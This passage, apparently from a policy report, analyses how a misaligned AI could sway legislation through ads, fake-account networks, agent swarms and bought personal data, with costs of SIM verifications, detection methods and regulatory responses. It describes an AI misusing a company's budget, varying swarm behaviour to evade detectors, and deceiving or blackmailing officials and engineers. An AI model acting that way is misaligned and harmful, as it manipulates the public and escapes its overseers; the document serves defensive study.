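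Taiwan and Singapore did require advertiser verification. In Meta's own tests, it immediately reduced scam ads there by as much as 29%. Staff wrote these figures for internal use, so they are less likely to be public relations. But they come from selected documents seen by journalists, and "as much as" suggests that some results were lower.

Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside stronger tools. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

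### Taiwan's larger numbers

Taiwan's government reports far bigger reductions. A 2023 law covered only financial advertisers, but the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024 brought ad platforms in general under supervision. ECCT's *MODA introduces anti-scam rules* (2024) summarises the rules that followed. Platforms must verify the advertiser and whoever funds the ad, and remove a scam ad within 24 hours of a notice, or face fines of up to NT$25 million. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's profit in Taiwan.

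Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lets platforms verify advertisers remotely or in person. A remote check combines an identity document with a second method, which may be a digital signature, a match with a bank account, a live video call or a one-time password. These methods differ greatly in strength, since a one-time password shows control of a phone or inbox, while a live video call is meant to show a face. Someone who places ads on another's behalf must show their own identity document and proof of authority.

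The table compares the results.

| What fell | By how much | Over what period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads in Meta's tests | Up to 29% | Immediately after verification began | Carrier Management |
| Investment scam ads in Taiwan | 96% | About a year | Carrier Management |
| Impersonation scam ads in Taiwan | 94% | About a year | Carrier Management |
| Reported cases in Taiwan | 43% | August 2024 to July 2026 | KOCPC |
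| Financial losses in Taiwan | 71% | August 2024 to July 2026 | KOCPC |

One reason for the gap is that the ministry's two figures cover the kinds of scam that Taiwan had fought hardest, whereas Meta's covers scam ads in general.

Besides requiring verification and imposing fines, Taiwan's government also built an AI system to scan ads, opened a portal for public reports and shared intelligence with platforms. Officials have credited different measures for what looks like the same fall in impersonation ads. The ministry said AI scanning had reduced fake celebrity ads from over 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, linked a drop of more than 94% in impersonation ads to the new law. Nobody can separate the two effects from these figures, because Taiwan introduced the measures together and had no comparison group.

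Counting is another source of difference. The ministry relied partly on reports from the public, and just 28 people sent most of the tips to its app. If they had lost interest, the number of reports would have fallen whatever the scammers did. May 2024 might also have been an unusually bad month, in which case some of the decline would have happened anyway. The results for victims are smaller but still substantial. According to KOCPC, reported cases fell by 43% and losses by 71%. In a 2026 survey by GASA, an anti-scam alliance, 82% of respondents in Taiwan still reported exposure to investment scams, though not only through ads.

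Meta's 29% is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone, at least at first. That effect might grow as banned advertisers run out of identities, or shrink as they learn to obtain new ones. Taiwan's figures are better evidence of the effect of a full programme with penalties that a platform can't ignore.

### Blocked ads that moved abroad

Displacement occurs when harmful activity shifts to another place or method because one route is closed. Meta's documents contain an unusually clear case. Many scammers target several countries in a single campaign. When Taiwan's rules stopped an unverified advertiser there, Meta's delivery system automatically spent the money showing the same ads in the other countries. Staff noted that both the revenue and the harm had moved, and concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless Meta enforced it worldwide.

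An AI trying to influence a particular law would gain much less from moving its ads to another country. A scammer can take money from victims anywhere, but an ad about a bill in Taiwan would achieve almost nothing in Brazil. National verification might therefore protect a country better against political persuasion than against fraud. That advantage disappears if the AI wants to shift opinion about AI in general, because any large audience will do. An AI targeting a particular law could also switch to other methods within the same country.

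### Who has to prove their identity now

Political advertisers were the first to face checks. Since 2018, Meta has required anyone placing political ads in the United States to provide a valid identity document and confirm a US address, and has shown users general details about the advertiser. The rule closed the simplest route that Russian advertisers used in 2016, but it applies only if the advertiser or the platform recognises an ad as political.

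The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, goes further. It requires political ads to carry a label naming the sponsor and limits the use of personal data to target them. It covers ads designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so in principle it would apply to the furniture retailer's ad against the purchase-approval bill. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. An AI there would have to get its message accepted as an ordinary commercial ad, so it matters a great deal how political ads are distinguished from commercial ones.

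The rules for other ads are patchy. In India, Meta introduced checks for securities and investment ads (Meta, 2025). For ads delivered to Thailand, it checks advertisers that meet its risk criteria. Those advertisers must name who benefits from an ad and who pays for it (Hyde-Carter, 2025).

In 2020, Google began moving towards verifying all its advertisers. Reuters reported that Google had verified more than 90% of advertisers, but in Communicate Online's *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025* a Google executive describes the figure as the share of ads seen that come from verified advertisers. The two measures can differ widely because a few large companies buy a great many ads. Meta wants verified advertisers to supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk small businesses, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser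 verification amid scam concerns*.

A misaligned AI with little money would most likely fall in the remaining 10%. It would spend too little to affect the total, and might have no record of broken rules. A target based on revenue encourages a platform to verify its biggest customers first, even though their identities are not in doubt.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. The Commission found that millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU. It also said that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically, a criticism that applies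 directly to an AI buying ads.

The Commission named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. Its finding is preliminary, and Meta can reply before any decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Stone answered, "We flat out reject this." He said Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025 and caught 92% of them before any user complained (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*).

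### From scams to persuasion

Statistics on how well ad review catches scams are a poor guide to how well it would stop persuasive ads, because scams break the platform's rules and a persuasive ad may be lawful and true. A reviewer that caught every scam would still approve an accurate ad about the cost of a new regulation, and should, because a trade association has every right to run it. Platforms would also get fewer complaints, because people who lose money to a fake investment have a reason to report it, but people who have changed their mind about a bill don't feel that anything has happened to them.

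The evidence on verification applies better to an AI, but the 29% could be too high or too low. Scammers can use their own identity documents or borrow an associate's. An AI acting alone has no face or passport, so a strict check might stop it more often than it stops scammers, but the check would not stop an agent like the furniture retailer's.

Scammers also need a steady supply of accounts because platforms keep banning them, and getting each new account verified adds to their costs. An AI running inoffensive ads could use one account for years and be verified only once.

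Naming the sponsor may do more good in politics than in fraud. Few scam victims study the small print, but journalists and rival campaigners look up who paid for political ads, and a surprising name can lead to news coverage. However, the label shows only who paid, not whether a person or a program chose the message. Anyone who looked up the ad against the approval rule would find that a furniture retailer had paid for it, and could easily assume that the retailer objected to red tape. The retailer's own staff would be much better placed to ask why the ad was running.

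## How do fake-account networks work, and what makes them cheap?

Fake accounts leave fewer records than ads but start without an audience, so people who use them for influence usually run many at once. A bot network is a group of fake accounts that software runs together. The accounts can repeat a message, share each other's posts until a recommendation system promotes them, or fill the replies under a news story so that a rare opinion looks common. AI has made the posts very cheap, but a network also needs phone numbers and internet addresses, which a language model can't generate.

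### What a network needs

Most platforms require SMS verification, in which they text a code to check that whoever opens an account controls a working phone number. SIM farms supply these codes in bulk. A SIM is the card that connects a phone to a mobile network, and a SIM farm is equipment that holds many of them, sometimes thousands, and handles the texts automatically.

The platform can also see the internet address from which each account connects. If a thousand supposedly unrelated accounts share one address, the platform can remove them all at once. Operators therefore send their traffic through proxies, which are other people's connections, so the accounts appear to be in different places.

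| What the network needs | Purpose | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | Passing SMS verification | Very little, because someone must still supply the SIM |
| Internet addresses | Making accounts look unconnected | Very little, because someone must still supply the connection |
| Accounts that survive | Continuing to post after the platform's later checks | Something, because agents can behave less uniformly than scripts |
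| Content | Posts, replies and conversation | A great deal, because models write it for almost nothing |

AI has also reduced the labour of running the accounts, as the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns of 2026 showed.

The trade in fake accounts is older than today's AI. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, found a large and surprisingly open market in fake accounts, mobile proxies and SMS codes. It thought the platforms' promises might have raised prices somewhat, but still judged manipulation cheap. In 2022 the same centre reported that €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 50 times as much as a like, probably in part because somebody had to write it, and AI now does that work.

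### The Cambridge price index

The best evidence on the price of phone verification is an index from the University of Cambridge. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December, analyses a year of the index's data.

The researchers found 17 sellers of SMS verifications, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten busiest. COTSI's *Methodology*, the index's own account of its method, lists five sellers as the basis for its prices, although the university puts the number in use at any one time at four. These sellers publish their prices and stock through APIs, and a script collects the figures. If seller i charges pᵢ and has nᵢ verifications available, the average price is

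P = Σ pᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ,

so a seller with a large stock counts for more. At its launch in July 2024 the index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column shows the cost of 10,000 verifications.

| Country | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
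|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that prices might be higher for messaging apps because they vet new users more strictly, and called X "quite lax".

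These are advertised prices, and the index doesn't record how many verifications people buy. Anton Dek, the study's lead author, points out that it also misses governments that run their own equipment. This gap is minor for an AI acting alone, which would have to use the commercial market. The sellers already trade through software, so they would have no easy way to tell an AI agent from any other customer. Payment could be harder, because many sellers use Russian or Chinese payment systems, which an agent with a European company's card might be unable to use.

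When the researchers tried the service, verifications for US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers, which businesses rent in bulk, often carry data that identifies their origin, and many platforms block them. Numbers from ordinary mobile carriers are much harder to tell apart from those of normal customers.

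A low price can therefore mislead. If the buyer also pays for failed attempts, the average cost of each success is the price per attempt divided by the success rate. At the average US price, that is $1.24 with a 21% success rate and $0.29 with a 90% rate. The two sellers probably didn't charge the same price, so these figures only illustrate how much reliability can matter.

### What would ten thousand accounts cost?

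A scammer needs each account to earn more than it costs. Suppose an account brings in $2 before the platform removes it. The scammer makes $1.74 per account at the US price but loses $2.93 at the Japanese price. Running more accounts in Japan would only increase the loss, so a rational scammer would leave that market.

Someone who wants to change a law doesn't need any account to earn back its price. For a government or a large company, $49,300 is roughly the yearly cost of one employee. The Japanese price might make such a buyer choose a different method, but they could still afford the campaign. At the prices Ali and colleagues paid for Facebook ads in 2019, the same money would have bought 3.2 to 4.5 million impressions.

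A misaligned AI could seek as much influence as a government with as little money as a small-time scammer. If it had to earn its own money, the Japanese price would be a real obstacle. If it controlled a company's marketing budget, a $2,600 payment might go unnoticed, but $49,300 would probably prompt questions. If the company were a furniture retailer, for example, an accountant might also question a payment of any size to a seller of SMS codes.

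A misaligned AI might need far fewer than 10,000 accounts. Researchers have found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At the average price for X, verifying that many accounts once would cost $114.

However, a verified account isn't the same as an account that lasts. SMS verification happens mostly at the start, and the platform can remove the account the next day. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals". If r is the share of verified accounts that survive long enough to be useful, the cost of a useful account becomes

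C = p / (s × r).

If 90% of verifications succeed and a hypothetical 10% of accounts survive, 10,000 useful accounts would cost about $28,900 at the US price and $548,000 at the Japanese price, excluding proxies and the computing power to run the accounts. Halving the survival rate raises this cost as much as doubling the price of a verification, so a platform can make fake accounts more expensive by removing more of them, even if SIM card laws don't change.

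### Price rises before elections

Dek and colleagues also looked for signs of political campaigns in the data. They examined prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

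Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. A message to a Brazilian voter from a foreign number would look odd, so anyone targeting Brazil has to buy Brazilian numbers. But a Facebook account registered in one country can comment on another country's election without most users noticing.

This is plausible, but a price can also rise because supply falls, for example if a platform tightens its checks before a vote. The increases, about 11 cents for Telegram and 15 cents for WhatsApp at the average prices, are too small to deter buyers. They could serve as a warning that many people are buying accounts, but an AI that needed a few hundred would hardly affect the price.

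Differences between platforms limit what any one country can do. Expensive Japanese phone numbers give some protection to Japanese users of WhatsApp, but much less to Japanese users of Instagram, because the fake accounts there can come from cheaper countries. X has started to show an account's country of origin. The Cambridge team supports such labels, but notes that many of the sellers also offer ways around them.

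### How swarms of AI agents differ from older networks

In an older bot network, a person wrote the messages, set the schedule and told the accounts what to share. This made the output repetitive, and detectors look for repetition. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, that AI agents remove this weakness. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

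According to Schroeder and colleagues, a swarm of AI agents can follow an online community closely enough to learn its slang and concerns, and then join it. The agents can post at different hours and in different voices. They can try many versions of a message and share the ones that get a response with each other. Because they can run continuously, they can stay in a community for months before anyone has reason to suspect them. Schroeder and colleagues think the main danger is false consensus. People often judge what is normal by what those around them seem to think, and a swarm can imitate many independent people who happen to agree.

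A network that works by repetition needs a lot of accounts, so the price of phone numbers for SMS verification directly limits it. A swarm that works by joining communities is less limited by that price because it needs fewer accounts, but it must keep each one running for longer.

Most of these abilities already exist separately. Models can write convincingly in different voices, and the agents in AISI's incident kept up several identities at once. But nobody has shown a swarm that combines all of these abilities and operates on a real platform for months, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional. Keeping agents constantly active is also an ongoing expense.

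The article's definition of a swarm depends little on the attacker being human. A misaligned AI would have more trouble than a human attacker paying for its agents, but less need to recruit or brief them if they were copies of itself.

### The Southern California simulation

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues tested whether AI agents would work together if nobody told them how. The team, led from the University of Southern California (USC), built a simulated social network similar to X with 50 agents. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

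The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and agree on a common strategy. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
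| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | n/a |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | n/a |

Telling the operators who their teammates were increased their coordination nearly as much as letting them plan together. An AI that ran every account itself would know this from the start. But even the operators who knew only the goal mostly shared each other's posts, perhaps because the hashtag helped them recognise their allies.

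The paper describes the agents as working "even without human guidance", but this is true only of their tactics. The researchers gave them the goal and told them to run an influence campaign, so the experiment isn't evidence that agents would start one. The researchers also gave them accounts, so the experiment left out the cost that the Cambridge index measures.

A bigger problem is that the ordinary users were also language models, and a model playing a voter may be much easier to sway than a real voter. Operators also made up a fifth of the population, a far larger share than any bot network could achieve on a large platform. Even so, better coordination increased re-shares but not comments or the diversity of the operators' audience.

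Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later repeated the experiment with 500 agents and got consistent results. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, used up to 100,000 agents. They measured how far simulated campaigns moved a simulated public's opinions, compared with matching runs that had no operators, and they state that this doesn't estimate persuasion in the real world. Using more agents makes chance results less likely, but the audiences in both experiments were still simulated.

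### Controls on phone numbers

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification, and argues that stricter SIM regulation elsewhere would discourage manipulation. The comparison supports this argument, but it can't separate the effect of identity checks from that of expensive SIMs. Russia also requires identification to buy a SIM, yet its verifications were the cheapest of the five countries, so such a rule is evidently not enough if sellers can still get registered cards in bulk.

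SIM registration also burdens honest people. Some have no identity documents, and some, such as dissidents and whistleblowers, have good reason not to attach their name to a phone. A country that already registers SIMs could gain more by enforcing its rules than by adding new ones.

A 2025 Russian law took a different approach by banning people from registering accounts for others. By September, sellers had stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers. That is a strong result for Russian numbers, but sellers based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries, a displacement like the one Meta's staff saw with scam ads.

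The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. Before the ban, the Home Office's *Government Response to the Consultation Preventing the use of SIM farms* found the equipment on popular online marketplaces at low prices, with little or no check on the buyer. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, with its provisions starting in stages, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Some earlier accounts dated the ban to 2025, when it was still a bill. In July, the Home Office published *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), guidance for police and the public that also covers legitimate uses.

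*Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) includes a statement by the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, that the ban on SIM farms is now in force. The ban covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or interchangeably. The article also describes an operation in which a mobile company identified suspected SIM farms and passed the information to police, who made eight arrests and recovered over a million stolen card details.

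That operation concerned fraudulent text messages. The National Crime Agency, which took part, says SIM farms also let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts" (Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*). But the arrests don't show that fake accounts have become harder to get. A lasting rise in the UK price from its former $0.10 would be better evidence, and the Cambridge index could detect one.

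In January 2026 Lord Davies of Gower warned that the draft law didn't cover eSIMs, which are SIMs built into a phone as software (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Dek says that platforms find an eSIM from an ordinary carrier as hard to recognise as a physical card, so a ban on physical cards alone would encourage sellers to switch to eSIMs.

The ban is still worthwhile because it lets police act against equipment before they can prove a fraud. It would affect an AI only indirectly, since the AI would never own a SIM farm and would pay more for numbers or buy them from another country.

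Platforms can treat some phone numbers as less trustworthy than others when verifying accounts. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv et al., 2014) examined Google accounts that sellers had verified by phone. Many sellers avoided paying for SIM cards by using free internet phone services. Prices for the accounts fell by 30–40%, until Google penalised verifications from the carriers that sellers abused most. The study covers one company and a market that has since changed a good deal. It suggests that phone verification works only as long as numbers cost something, and that a platform can restore some of that cost by being selective about which numbers it accepts.

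### Action against proxy networks

A fake-account network needs internet addresses as well as phone numbers, though the addresses have had less attention. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had dismantled a service that rented out connections through infected home computers. It had drawn on more than 19 million internet addresses. Customers used the service mainly for fraud and other crimes, but the same kind of connection can hide the origin of a bot network.

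The size of that network suggests that the police can remove many addresses in one operation, but also that many are available to the next seller. The Cambridge index doesn't track the price of addresses, so it can't show whether the takedown raised it. Proxies also have lawful uses, such as checking how a website appears abroad, so a general ban would be harder to justify than a ban on SIM farms. Platforms can also help by banning an internet address after a failed registration, which Dek notes some do. An operator with poor phone numbers then uses up addresses as well.

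### Detecting coordinated accounts

Detectors look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. To compare two posts, software can turn each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the lists are a and b, their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the posts have little in common. Orlando and colleagues used this measure for the figures on posts in the table, where operators scored about 0.9 and ordinary users about 0.6. The agents wrote every post afresh, and they still ended up sounding alike.

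That gap probably makes the detector look better than it is. The operators were all promoting the same candidate, while the ordinary users had different profiles and no common task. Members of a genuine campaign group would also resemble each other, so they would be harder to tell from a swarm, but the simulation didn't include such a group.

Agents can vary their behaviour to avoid detection. Nobody told the operators in the USC simulation to do this, but an agent with that aim could write in different styles, post at irregular times and ignore its teammates. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistics of real grassroots movements. Detectors that depend on similar wording will get worse as models improve.

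Other signs are harder to change. Accounts that never share each other's posts look independent, but they lose the boost that sharing gives them. Waiting weeks between posts makes accounts less conspicuous but also less effective. Rewording posts also doesn't hide the accounts' phone numbers or internet addresses, which may come from the same few sellers. Nobody seems to have measured how much effectiveness a network loses by varying its behaviour, but the loss would matter least to an AI with a few hundred accounts and no deadline.

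The risk of flagging real people limits how strict a fake-account detector can be. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine accounts would flag 9,000 fake accounts and about 100,000 genuine ones. Over nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine, so the platform can't simply delete them all. It can ask flagged accounts for further proof, such as a new phone check or proof of personhood, which shows that one real human holds the account. It can also stop counting their likes and shares when it decides what to recommend, which does less harm to a real person than a ban.

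Platforms may be reluctant to search thoroughly for bots. Luca Luceri, who worked on the USC simulation, says that removing bots can reduce the number of active users, and platforms' income depends on that number. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want the law to require continuous detection, with public audits and published figures on bot traffic. They also warn that a government could abuse such a law to punish platforms it dislikes. Auditing how accounts behave is less open to this abuse than judging whether their posts are true, because the auditor doesn't have to take a political position.

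The developer of a misaligned AI might be best placed to detect a fake-account network. A platform has to work out that several hundred accounts belong together, while a developer that hosts the model can see the same agent writing for all of them. Anthropic took two months to notice a single false tip to the police, but hundreds of invented shopkeepers complaining about the same bill would leave a much larger trace. The developer would still have to look for that trace, and it would have no logs to search if the model were open-weight.

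## What would data brokers add?

Someone who buys ads or runs fake accounts can reach many people while knowing little about them. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data about people who are not their customers, could supply that information. A misaligned AI might use it to tailor a message to each member of a large audience, or to learn enough about a few people, such as officials or engineers, to pressure or deceive them. Tailored messages usually work little better than one good message sent to everyone, but data on a few well-placed people could be worth far more than it costs.

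### What brokers hold

*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) reports that brokers copy public records, put code into mobile apps and pay other companies for data on their customers. They infer some of what they can't collect, then group people into lists, such as heavy coffee drinkers or elderly Americans.

Data brokers let buyers choose from a list of variables. One broker offered researchers at Duke University about 740. Another offered 475, including occupation, ethnicity, clothing size, political donations and an interest in casinos.

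Some brokers sell records of phones' movements under device numbers instead of names and call this data anonymous, but removing the names offers little protection. Sherman and colleagues cite research in which 15 demographic details could identify 99.98% of Americans in a dataset. One location broker also offered to add habits and interests, inferred from people's movements, to a list of named people, which implies that it could match phones to names.

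Data brokers' data is often wrong. One broker promised 90% accuracy but seemed to check only the email addresses. People's beliefs are harder to get right than their email addresses. *Accuracy of Microtargeted Policy Positions* compared survey answers with estimates of voters' views that were available to campaigns in the 2012 US election. The estimates were right between 36% and 82% of the time, depending on the issue and the state.

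### The Duke purchase test

The Duke team wanted to know whether a foreign government could buy data on US military personnel. It searched 533 brokers' websites for terms such as "military" and "veteran", then contacted 12 brokers from a US web address and bought data from three. All three sold to it again when it later approached them from an address ending in .asia. The team obtained eight datasets in total, all identifying people by name.

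The records cost between $0.12 and $0.32 per person. One dataset covered 15,000 people and showed which of 15 health conditions each had. It cost $3,300, or about $0.22 per person. Larger orders cost much less per person. At one broker's listed prices, basic contact details would cost $600 for 5,000 people and $10,000 for 500,000.

The brokers' checks on buyers varied widely. Five of the 12, including all three that sold data, required nothing beyond payment details. One of those had first asked to verify the team's identity, but dropped the request when the team agreed to pay a different way. Six brokers insisted on a phone call, which was partly a sales pitch. Two objected that the team had no website or wasn't a verified company. Another refused to sell location data around sensitive places such as military bases, schools and hospitals. When the team used the .asia address, one seller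 held back income and credit data because it couldn't vet the buyer, but supplied the rest.

Buying data may be slightly harder for a hostile stranger than it was in the test, because Duke's address was on the invoices and could have reassured a broker who noticed it. But the team avoided lying. Justin Sherman, the lead author, told The Record that the study was "kind of the floor" of what a foreign power could do, since spies can use deception, shell companies or hacking.

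The human buyers worked mostly through email and online forms, which an AI agent can also use. An AI acting alone would fail the stricter checks, as the Duke team did, but could buy similar data from a less careful seller. The cautious brokers mainly looked for a website and a real company, so an agent working for the furniture retailer would pass their checks more easily than the researchers did.

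### Does personal data make a message more persuasive?

Microtargeting means using personal traits to decide which message each person sees. A campaign without it can still send everyone its single best message, so the value of the data depends on how much more persuasive targeted messages are than that one.

*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes an experiment that Ben Tappin and colleagues published in 2023. They first showed over 23,000 people video ads about a US immigration bill or universal basic income, and measured which ads changed which people's views. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants either the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, an ad that a model had picked using one to four of the person's traits, or no ad. Picking an ad by a single trait, such as party affiliation, was 70% more effective than showing everyone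 the best overall ad, and using more traits added nothing.

The 70% is relative, so if the best single ad raised support by 2 percentage points, the targeted ads would raise it by 3.4. The advantage depended on the issue. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeted ads on immigration were over twice as persuasive as the best single ad. In a further experiment, the researchers also varied which issue each person saw an ad about, and targeting no longer beat one well-tested ad.

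Tappin's team chose among finished ads, whereas an AI can write a new message for every reader. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this approach on 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). GPT-4 wrote each participant an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some got a generic argument, some got one tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, and some got one tailored to traits they didn't have. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

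| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). They did significantly worse on China and NATO. They scored higher only on digital privacy. Messages tailored to the wrong traits worked just as well on that issue, so a good match can't explain the result. Each extra trait added a statistically insignificant 0.13 points. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off.

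Later experiments also found that tailoring messages to the individual added little or nothing. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with about 1,800 people each, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4's messages moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did not clearly beat a generic one. The studies were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points but could have missed a smaller one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was large enough to detect a smaller benefit. Across 76,977 people who talked with an AI, personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point.

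Some research is more favourable to tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* matched political ads to people's personalities and estimated that this would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, it measured how persuasive people found the ads, which *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats as a separate outcome from attitude change because the two often diverge. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of personality targeting, so labels alone are a weak defence wherever that benefit is real.

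*Sensed but Not Told* describes a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given demographic data, outperformed human debaters. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the same experiment as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn a 33% chance into about 48%. But a comparison with human debaters would combine the benefit of the data with the benefit of using GPT-4, so the 81.2% can't measure the effect of the data alone.

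Donations are a tougher test of persuasion than opinions because participants have to give up money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed people charity appeals and let them donate part of a $0.10 bonus. Personalised appeals did better in one of their two experiments, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse in the other.

Participants in these experiments mostly described themselves, so the AI had accurate information. A buyer of broker data would have less accurate information, because brokers' records contain errors and guesses. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, messages based on wrong traits had half the effect of generic ones. Newer models may tailor messages better than GPT-4 did in July 2023, but they would still be using the broker's inaccurate data.

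Bought data looks even worse given its price. Half a million contact records cost $10,000, which would have bought more than half a million Facebook impressions in 2019. An AI with $20,000 could spend half on data and half on targeted ads, or spend it all on a generic ad and show it about twice as often. If persuasion rises in proportion to impressions, each targeted impression would have to be twice as persuasive to match the generic ad, and only Tappin's immigration result showed an advantage that large. That result required targeting by only one trait, which an AI could probably do with an ad platform's own tools.

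Data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for deciding what to tell them. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no overall effect on turnout but did affect it in some subgroups. A broker's list could help an AI find, for example, small-business owners in three marginal districts and avoid paying to reach everyone else.

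### Learning about a few people

A committee vote or a safety review may depend on a handful of people. One accurate detail can make a false message to them believable, whereas an average gain of half a point is of no use with so few people. An engineer has more reason to trust an email that mentions her branch office and her recent house move. Data about debts, gambling or an illness that someone has kept from an employer also offers leverage. Sherman and colleagues warn that a hostile buyer could use such information for blackmail.

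Location data has already exposed individuals. New York Times reporters used a dataset they had received to track military officials with security clearances as they drove home. A nonprofit bought data that seemed to come from apps, including a gay dating app, and used it to identify a priest and reveal his sexuality. People did the analysis in both cases, but current AI can easily search a large table for one person's movements.

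These cases show that data can expose someone, but not that the person would then do what a blackmailer asked. The Duke team argued that coercion was a risk but didn't test it. Experimenters can show ads to thousands of volunteers, but they can't ethically threaten an official, and people who give in to pressure have good reason to keep quiet. As a result, there is no estimate of how well coercion works that is comparable to the percentage-point effects from the advertising experiments.

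Price would hardly limit this use. Brokers sell contacts by the thousand, and one quoted the Duke team a minimum order of $1,000, but that is little to pay if the list contains one person who can approve or block a decision. Exposure is the greater risk for the AI. Someone who is blackmailed can go to the police, so a cautious AI would probably prefer to deceive people with false messages, which they may never notice.

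### Would the law stop an AI buyer?

Two US measures restrict sales to foreign buyers. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars brokers from passing sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies based in or controlled from those countries. Military status counts as sensitive under the act, so it covers lists like the ones Duke bought. The Justice Department's bulk data rule, which took effect in April 2025, also covers Cuba and Venezuela. It generally applies only above set quantities, such as health data on more than 10,000 people, but has no minimum for certain data about government personnel.

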